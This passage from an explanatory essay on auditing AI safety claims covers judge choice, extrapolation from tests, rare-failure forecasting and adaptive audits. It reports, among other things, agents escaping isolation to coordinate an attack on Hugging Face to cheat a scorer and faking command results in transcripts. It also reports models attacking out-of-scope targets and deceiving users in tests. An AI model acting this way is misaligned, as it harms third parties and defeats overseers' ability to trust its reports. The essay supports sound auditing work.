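They also want auditors to protect the criteria against gaming. If a developer knows the exact test, it can train the model to pass without improving its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI built several of Astra's tests, including the one with access barriers, only after training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them. A developer could still train its next model on such tests. An auditor can publish the definitions and keep the scenarios secret, or write new scenarios for each audit.

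### Who decides what is reasonable

The range of results across specifications depends on which specifications the auditor includes. A hostile auditor could widen it by adding an absurdly strict judge, and a friendly one could narrow it by leaving out inconvenient specifications. In the comparison of three models, Grok-4.3 flagged only 11 of the 360 conversations, while GPT-5.5 flagged 125. Grok-4.3 may be a reasonable judge with a high standard of proof, or it may just be lax. Excluding it shrinks the range across judges for GPT-5.5 from 80–95% to 80–82%.

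Fogliato and colleagues concede that what counts as reasonable is itself a substantive choice, and that the analysis is only as informative as the alternatives it includes. They limit the alternatives by keeping the definition of the concept fixed and varying only how they measure it, using options that make sense for the task. If changing the judge then reverses the order of two systems on the same conversations, nobody can attribute the order to the systems alone. They add that a gap between two systems that is smaller than the shift between measurement specifications probably shouldn't decide whether a developer releases a model.

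This reply works better for casting doubt on a result than for confirming one. One reasonable alternative that reverses a ranking makes the ranking unreliable, even if the auditor hasn't listed every alternative. A narrow range is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have left out an alternative that would have widened it. Fogliato and colleagues chose their judges deliberately rather than at random, so the 80–95% range has no confidence level.

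Keeping the concept fixed also leaves out what may be the largest differences. The two rewrites of OpenAI's claim use different concepts, and their rates differ 220-fold, more than any change of judge produced in the ASSERT study. An auditor can't settle by analysis whether overstated confidence counts as misalignment, but it can report both rates and explain which decision each one suits. It can at least test the judges beforehand on clear cases where human experts agree, and drop any that get those wrong.

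### From test cases to real traffic

If we accept the specification behind the 82%, GPT-5.5 misleads the user in 18% of the test conversations. The study samples from the conversations that Grok-4.3 would generate from those scenarios, all of which were designed to provoke deception, so the 18% can't be read as the rate among real users. Sampling more conversations of the same kind would make the 18% more precise, but the auditor would still learn nothing about ordinary use.

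Chouldechova and colleagues warn that using adversarial tests to measure typical use will probably vastly overstate the rate. Generated tests can also understate it, since the generator may leave out situations that real users create. Fogliato and colleagues add that a high score with one simulated user may only mean that this user gave the model fewer chances to go wrong.

The auditor needs a separate argument to apply a test result to real traffic. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's real conversations put it under the kinds of pressure in the ASSERT tests, and it misleads users in 18% of those. Those deceptive conversations make up 0.36% of all conversations. The tests provide no evidence about the other 98%. If the chatbot misleads users in 1% of those, the overall rate is about 1.3%, and if it does so in 0.01%, the overall rate is about 0.37%. The auditor would have to establish the 2% from real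 logs, sample the remaining conversations, and show that the generated scenarios are similar in difficulty to the real ones.

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change the measured rate. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. An auditor estimating the rate in real use would need to know how often customers spell out that limit.

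A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison, but the check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research also tested Astra and saw signs of suspicion in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

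Starting from real conversations, as in the Codex simulation, shortens the argument. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT before releasing GPT-5.5. It had the new model rewrite the last answer in anonymised conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of answers might break its harassment policy. It also used the method on the previous model, whose real traffic it could examine directly, and found that the estimates differed from the rates in that traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates sometimes contain significant bias. The 0.056% is also not a residual error rate, because it leaves out the safeguards that act after the model, and OpenAI expects the rate in actual use to be lower.

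An auditor with a complete log can sample real conversations at random, so it needs no such argument for the period the log covers. It still has to write down what counts as deception. Real conversations also lack the list of established facts that came with each ASSERT scenario, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the model's answer was true.

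## Safety claims that a random sample cannot settle

An auditor with a complete log and a written definition of deception can use a random sample to put an upper limit on how often a model deceives its users. A random sample cannot settle some other safety claims, for five reasons. The claims in the table are invented.

| Obstacle | Example of a claim | Why reading more records doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
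| The failure is too rare | "Fewer than one answer in ten million helps with a biological weapon" | The sample would need tens of millions of records |
| There is only one case | "We were right to release this model" | A single decision has no population and so no error rate |
| Attackers adapt | "Nobody can talk the model out of refusing" | The log doesn't contain the requests attackers will try next |
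| The developer withholds records | "This log shows everything our agents did" | The auditor can only draw from the records it receives |
| The system changes | "Our classifier works" | Next month's classifier isn't in this month's log |

### Failures too rare to appear

An auditor needs about 30 million independent records with no failures to show that the failure rate is below one in ten million, by the formula for a clean sample (3 divided by 0.0000001). An expert who spent five minutes on each record would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years. An AI reviewer could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged one clean record in 10,000, experts would have 3,000 false alarms to check.

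Even very low failure rates matter because developers handle so many requests. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in ten million means 100 failures a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so they use each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000, an ordinary test will almost certainly record a refusal, even though the elicitation probability is 0.01%. But if users send 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

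Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000, then extrapolate from the ten highest to the worst query in a much larger set. To do this, they convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's assumption, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

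Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this method on the company's Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

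Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key term, and its forecasts were much more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The extrapolation assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Attackers who change their methods break the first assumption. The second assumption is hard to check with only ten points, and the test set may be too small to include the most extreme kinds of query. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to ten million would go ten times further.

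The method also gives no confidence interval, so an auditor can't report its forecast as an upper limit. A forecast that the worst query will succeed 10% of the time is a good reason to delay a release, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety.

*Importance sampling* is another way to study rare failures. The auditor makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in ten million tries, and the auditor changes the sampling so that harmful answers come up 100,000 times as often. About 30 of 3,000 answers would then be harmful. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a failure brings the estimate back to one in ten million.

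To use importance sampling, the auditor must know exactly how much more likely the changed sampling procedure made each answer, which usually requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The changed procedure must also be able to produce every kind of harmful answer. If it favors answers that begin by agreeing to the request but never produces harmful answers hidden in a story, the estimate omits the hidden ones. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to make their own method more efficient, but they did not test it.

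### Attackers who adapt

A random sample measures how well a system does on average, but attackers look for the requests it handles worst. An auditor can search for those requests too, choosing each test based on the previous answers. The auditor can't estimate an average from these results, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what the auditor can conclude from them.

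They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. The group must also make up at least a set share of all inputs, which was 5% in their experiments. The audit tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that its search will settle on a failure mode within a set number of tests, called the budget.

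The system has a failure mode if the evidence rules out the model's hypothesis, and it has passed this particular audit if the evidence rules out the auditor's.

Both tests use betting, like Lin and colleagues' confidence sequence. Suppose the threshold is 90% correct answers. The auditor picks a group of inputs where it suspects the system falls short, and bets that the system gets only 70% of them right. A correct answer multiplies the auditor's pot by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the system is right exactly 90% of the time on that group, the pot stays the same on average.

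If no failure mode exists, the auditor can't find a group that gives it an advantage, however it chooses. As before, the auditor can rule out the hypothesis at 95% confidence once the pot reaches 20 times its starting value. Five wrong answers out of 14 would multiply the pot by about 25. The auditor can switch groups after any answer and stop at any time.

To test its own hypothesis, the auditor starts a second pot after using up its budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully rule out this hypothesis earlier. The auditor now bets that the system does well on the groups its search selects. If it bets on 98% correct answers, 36 correct answers in a row will bring the pot to 20 times its starting value, and the system passes.

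A pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor searches well enough to eventually settle on groups that score below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. With such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, so passing means no failure mode exists. Real budgets are finite, and Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's quality to future work.

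The adaptive auditor was tested on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold, so a random sample large enough to estimate the average well would have given no sign of a problem. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories. In simulations, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a known failure mode.

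The minimum group size is a serious limitation for safety audits. With a minimum of 5% and a threshold of 83%, a system could fail every time on a type of request that makes up 0.8% of its traffic and still count as robust if it got everything else right, because any group large enough to qualify would score at least 84%. In a log of a million requests, that would allow 8,000 failures. An auditor could set a smaller minimum or a higher threshold, but would need a larger budget. Attackers may need only one wording that works, and they can write requests unlike any that the auditor tried.

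### Withheld records

If a developer deletes its hundred worst exchanges before handing over a log, no random sample of that log will contain them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to rule out significant deception only at the highest level of their scale, which isn't yet feasible.

Auditors can also ask the developer direct questions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, the company answered an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such a checklist can clear up misunderstandings, and it makes a later lie easier to prove, but the auditor still relies on the developer's word. An auditor gets better evidence by comparing records from two separate systems, as METR did in its investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents.

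### Investigating a single incident

An auditor can't estimate an error rate from one decision or incident, but it can establish what happened, what the people involved knew and whether they followed the developer's rules. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation.

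In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings of two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

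#### How the investigators got their transcripts

On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts of agent runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and checked whether it had transcripts from the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents in METR's transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

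For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found by searching all ExploitGym runs in the relevant week for the message board's address. With the earlier set, this made about 1,300. METR drew another 100 random messages and identified the likely author of 99. In 93 cases it also found the exact action that posted the message.

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. With one author missing out of 100, the exact binomial lower limit is 95.3%, so "well over" is slightly more than the sample alone can justify. The check also depends on the board's records being complete. OpenAI supplied the copy of those records too, and before it made the copy, some agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but can't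 rule it out.

#### Who read the transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers read selected passages. METR found the model unreliable. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident that investigators would have noticed if it had.

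The agents had tampered with some of the evidence by faking the recorded result of a command in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The faked results METR found were obvious small tests. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, partly because its search missed some that the researchers found in other ways.

#### An account of one event

The percentages METR reports describe only the agents on the message board. For example, of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. We can't infer from this how often OpenAI's agents attack other companies, because the transcripts came from agents that had used the board. OpenAI also withheld the exact number of agents it launched. If it launched 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and if it launched 80,000, they were 0.9%.

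Even the exact number wouldn't give a useful rate, because the agents recruited each other and their decisions were far from independent. Perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face if nobody had started a message board, so the 700 attackers are statistically closer to one observation than to 700.

The investigation therefore supports an account of what happened. That account is still valuable, because one well-documented case is enough to show that agents can coordinate an attack when their developer believes they are isolated. The investigation wasn't meant to determine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards work, since the agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

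### Safety arguments and opinions that expire

When an auditor can't measure a rate, it can test the developer's reasons for believing that a system is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out such reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument that connects a claim to its assumptions and the evidence for them. For example, a developer's argument that its chatbot won't enable a novice to make a biological weapon might rest on four assumptions.

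| Assumption | How the auditor tests it | What would end the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier stops nearly all such requests | Plant known cases, including disguised ones | A new classifier, or a new way round it |
| Staff suspend suspicious accounts within a day | Sample alerts at random | A surge in alerts, or fewer staff |
| Answers that get through leave out steps a novice needs | Have biologists assess the answers | A more capable model |
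| No other product bypasses the classifier | Compare billing and network records with the product list | A new product or custom build |

The auditor can still use sampling for some of these assumptions, such as the one about alerts. For the others, it looks for a counterexample. A single custom build without the classifier would disprove the last assumption.

An argument that needs all its assumptions to hold is weaker than any one of them. If it has four independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 81%. The argument may be stronger than this if the controls can back each other up and don't fail for the same reason. The 95% would be the auditor's judgement, so the auditor shouldn't present the 81% as a statistical confidence level.

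Financial auditors can also qualify an opinion when they lack evidence on one point, and AI evaluators can do something similar. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and warned in its summary that the result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating by the model.

An audit opinion can also become outdated. Suppose an auditor finds that at most 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the developer then moves 30% of the traffic to a new model. The old sample contains no information about the new model, so the upper limit on harmful answers across all traffic is now just over 30%. The new model is probably much safer than that, but the auditor needs new evidence to show it.

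Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding is valid and to withdraw it automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, do extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automatically monitor settings that change often. An opinion on the chatbot might lapse when the developer changes the model or classifier, and after 90 days in any case. The developer would have to report such changes, or the auditor would need its own way to detect them.

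### The charge of false comfort

Scholl argues in the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market in AI auditing would reward speed and low cost over safety. He criticises a proposal by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, to let developers choose among government-licensed verifiers and receive some protection from liability in return. Like Siegel-Singh, he compares this to the ratings that banks could shop around for before 2008. The rating agencies also had government approval, but any penalties came years later and were too small to threaten them.

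Regulators could stop developers from shopping around for auditors by assigning auditors at random. Scholl replies that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. That is a bigger problem for Fathom's proposal than for audits in general, since governments and charities can pay for better methods directly.

His warning about incentives is more serious for opinions than for error rates. Another auditor can show that a reported error rate was too low by drawing a new sample, but it is harder to prove that someone's judgement about four assumptions was too generous. The value of an opinion therefore depends on how often the auditor fails unsafe developers. Suppose half of all developers are unsafe and an auditor passes every safe one. If it also passes 90% of the unsafe ones, 47% of the developers it passes are unsafe, compared with 50% before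 the audit. If it passes only 20% of the unsafe ones, 17% are. Nobody has measured how often auditors of AI developers fail unsafe ones.

The main reply to Scholl is that outsiders have little other evidence to rely on. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more information isn't enough. If auditors refuse to judge anything they can't measure, the public has to depend on companies "checking their own homework". In the Hugging Face case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI then provided most of the rest.

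The same case gives some support to Scholl's worry about incentives, although METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can take them into account.

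On balance, a limited opinion is better than none if the auditor identifies what it couldn't check and is free to publish a bad result. The case for giving developers legal protection in return is much weaker, because a mistaken opinion would then both mislead people and make it harder for victims to sue. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors and revoke their accreditation if necessary. That body could plant known faults in test systems and publish how many each auditor finds.

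An auditor can also decline to give an opinion on a claim and publish its reasons. Financial auditors call this a *disclaimer of opinion*. Readers would still have only the developer's word for the claim, but they would know that the auditor had tried to check it and couldn't.
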